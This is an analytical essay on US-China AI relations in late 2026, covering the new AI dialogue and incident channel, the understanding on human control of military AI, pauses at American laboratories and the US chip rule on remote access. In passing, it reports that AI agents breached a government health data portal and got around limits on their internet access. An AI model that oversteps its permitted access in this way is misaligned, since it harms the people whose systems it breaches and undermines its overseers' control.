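The two governments have first addressed the danger of AI systems doing harm nobody ordered. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Less than two months later, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

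To judge what each act reveals about a state's aims, an observer can ask whether a state that meant to exploit an AI lead would have done the same. Copeland's trade expectations theory suggests also asking whether the act leads the other side to expect better or worse access to technology and markets.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials had already talked about AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, so both governments called the exchange planned for November the "next" one. China's Commerce Ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

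On 10 November Bessent said that the United States wanted the dialogue to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

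Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The leaders' meeting was separate from the planned exchange between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that the two governments had scheduled that exchange for 27 November. Whether the officials met remains unconfirmed, so the dialogue can be judged only by its stated aims.

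### Two versions of the same understanding

The September texts agree on the main points. The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the version in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, differ mainly in their name for the technology. The differences grew after Shenzhen. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported Xi's remarks on AI without mentioning military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding.

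| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| September agreement | A dialogue, an incident channel and another exchange by November | The same, with the next round in November |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomous AI in major military actions | AI always under human control |
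| International rules | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | A central role for the United Nations |

The two names could cause practical trouble because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far better than humans, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In a crisis, officials would need to know whether the term covered an accident with an ordinary system. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed research institute in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. These would make it easier to tell a broken promise from a misunderstanding, though they would not make either government more trustworthy.

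The military understanding is less well documented than an earlier, much narrower one. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent described the newer understanding in a television interview. If the two sides later disagree about what Trump and Xi said, they could end up in an argument like the one between Russia and the West over the NATO assurances of 1990.

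Each government's position on international rules suits its place in the race. A state that is behind gains from rules that would bind the leader, while the leader has more to lose from them. China's support for the United Nations is therefore weak evidence of how China would behave if it led, and Trump's opposition does not prove that he means to exploit the American lead.

### Accidents and misreading

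After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not launched an attack.

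The incident channel could help, but the September agreement left the details open. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

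A state that planned to exploit an AI lead would also want such a channel, because an accidental war could end its rise as easily as a preventive one. It might use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as a malfunction. Agreeing to the channel therefore reveals little about either government's aims, and it does not affect anyone's access to chips.

A channel that reduces the risk of accidental war makes waiting more attractive. This can still change a close decision between war and waiting, but it cannot make up for a large expected loss of power. In the earlier two-period example, war now was worth 1.5 to the declining state and waiting at most 1.4. If waiting also carries a 5% risk of an accidental war that would lower the state's payoff by 2, it is worth at most 1.3. A channel that cut the risk to 1% would raise this to 1.38, which is still less than the value of war. If waiting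 had been worth 1.55 before allowing for accidents, the same channel would raise its value from 1.45 to 1.53, and the state would wait.

Communication about AI also has to continue when relations are bad. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, so a trade dispute could interrupt it too. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

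Exchanging methods for testing AI models might reveal more about each government's aims than the channel does. A test for dangerous abilities shows what its designers think AI may soon be able to do, so a government guarding its lead would be reluctant to share its best tests. It would be more willing to share tests that help keep biological weapons from terrorists, who threaten both countries. Gilad Abiri, in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common requirements could make accidents less likely in both countries, but either government could still turn a compliant system against the other.

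The understanding about military decisions also deals mainly with accidents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. But a government that wanted to dominate others would also want control of its weapons, and a human can order a first strike with weapons that AI designed. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

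Keeping humans involved may be harder than agreeing to do so. Liao says China's armed forces have tried to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. If human review takes time, each side will be tempted to skip it in a crisis. Neither side can easily see whether the other's officers are weighing an AI's recommendation or just approving it.

### Pauses at American laboratories

American companies also slowed parts of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,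 then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

Chinese leaders could reasonably infer that American developers were having trouble controlling their systems. They could infer much less about how the American government would use a lead in AI, because even a government that planned to use AI against its rivals would have good reason to welcome a pause that made the systems more reliable.

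The pauses shortened the United States' lead only slightly. If Chinese developers kept working, a two-week halt would shorten a six-month lead by about 8%, and less if the American company continued its other research. The companies stopped voluntarily and could resume when they chose. China had no inspectors to confirm that the training had stopped, or that no one was doing similar work in secret.

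A pause might even alarm a rival, because it suggests that the systems have become powerful enough to worry their developers. Chinese leaders who had doubted that a breakthrough was near might take the pause as evidence that they were wrong.

The companies also could not speak for their government. As the September summit ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). A rival that heard both messages would have had more reason to base its plans on Trump's statement than on the companies'.

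The pauses would have been better evidence of restraint if the companies had given up part of their lead when nothing had gone wrong, and had let outsiders check. Amodei's evaluators could eventually do some of that checking, if China had reason to believe their reports. The pauses still suggest that leading developers can stop some of their training at short notice, which any agreement to slow down would require.

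### The chip rule

Until November, Chinese companies could use American chips they were not allowed to import by renting computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The requirement applies worldwide.

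The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed in the earlier training-limit example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for many business uses without a licence, but not enough to train a very large model in a reasonable time.

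The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Officials will review applications case by case rather than banning all exports, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get approval, but this requirement does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

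The American case for the rule is that a chip's location matters less than who uses it. A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if Chinese developers can rent the same chips in Malaysia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying it wants to stop foreign actors from using American technology to threaten national security. The same chips can train a model for designing medicines or one for breaking into power grids, and a supplier often cannot tell which its customer is building. Bessent says an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he says attackers are using. A state that wanted only security could accept all of these arguments.

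China objects that almost any restriction could be justified in this way. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The data-centre requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it affects Chinese companies with no ties to the armed forces. It also applies to business between China and third countries, which is why Guo called it "long-arm jurisdiction". The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

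Both arguments have force, so the rule is weak evidence of American aims. Suppose 90% of states that meant to exploit a lead would impose such a rule, and 80% of states that wanted only security would too. A Chinese leader who had thought the two motives equally likely should then lower the probability that the United States wants only security from 50% to about 47%. The 90% and 80% figures are invented, but any two that are close together give a similar result.

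The rule has a much clearer effect on what China can expect to obtain. It cuts off a source of computing power that Chinese companies were using and shows that the United States is willing to regulate their dealings in countries that have not taken sides. If Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide the future balance of power, the rule makes the decline they fear look more likely and deeper.

Some Chinese analysts blame American domestic politics for the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, attributes it to political pressure and power struggles between departments. There is some evidence for this. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the Commerce Department's rule while the Commerce Secretary was facing criticism for his oversight of chip exports to China. This explanation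 implies less American hostility, but it gives China no more confidence in its access to chips, because a supplier whose policy depends on domestic disputes is still unreliable.

Bessent is also the lead American official on relations with China, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* points out. He therefore offers China cooperation on AI safety while running the department that helped write the chip rule. He may see no contradiction, since the United States can want both fewer accidents and a longer lead. From China's perspective, however, the dialogue makes the competition safer without making it easier to keep up.

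The United States still lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. A state seeking dominance might refuse even these sales, or it might allow them to keep its rival dependent. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, but a buyer that expected its supplier to cut it off would do the same. If China succeeds, it will have less to fear from future restrictions, and the United States will lose some leverage.

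### China's response

China did not retaliate before the summit. Xi met Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. A weaker state would have reason to act this way whatever its long-term aims, so American leaders can learn little from the warm welcome about what China would do if it took the lead.

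China can also restrict American access to critical minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, and the suspension was due to end later in November. Restoring the ban would punish the United States for the chip rule, but it would also support the American argument that depending on China is dangerous. Both sides would then probably add restrictions, as in Copeland's trade-security spirals.

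Neither government has offered to limit its AI capabilities or how it would use a lead. Chan thinks a grand bargain is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. If so, American willingness to talk depends partly on the lead that worries China, and could fade if China caught up.

Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump has about two years left in office. Democrats, who did well in November's congressional elections, are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Chinese leaders could believe Trump and still expect his successor to further restrict China's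 access to chips, perhaps just as AI begins to change the balance of power.
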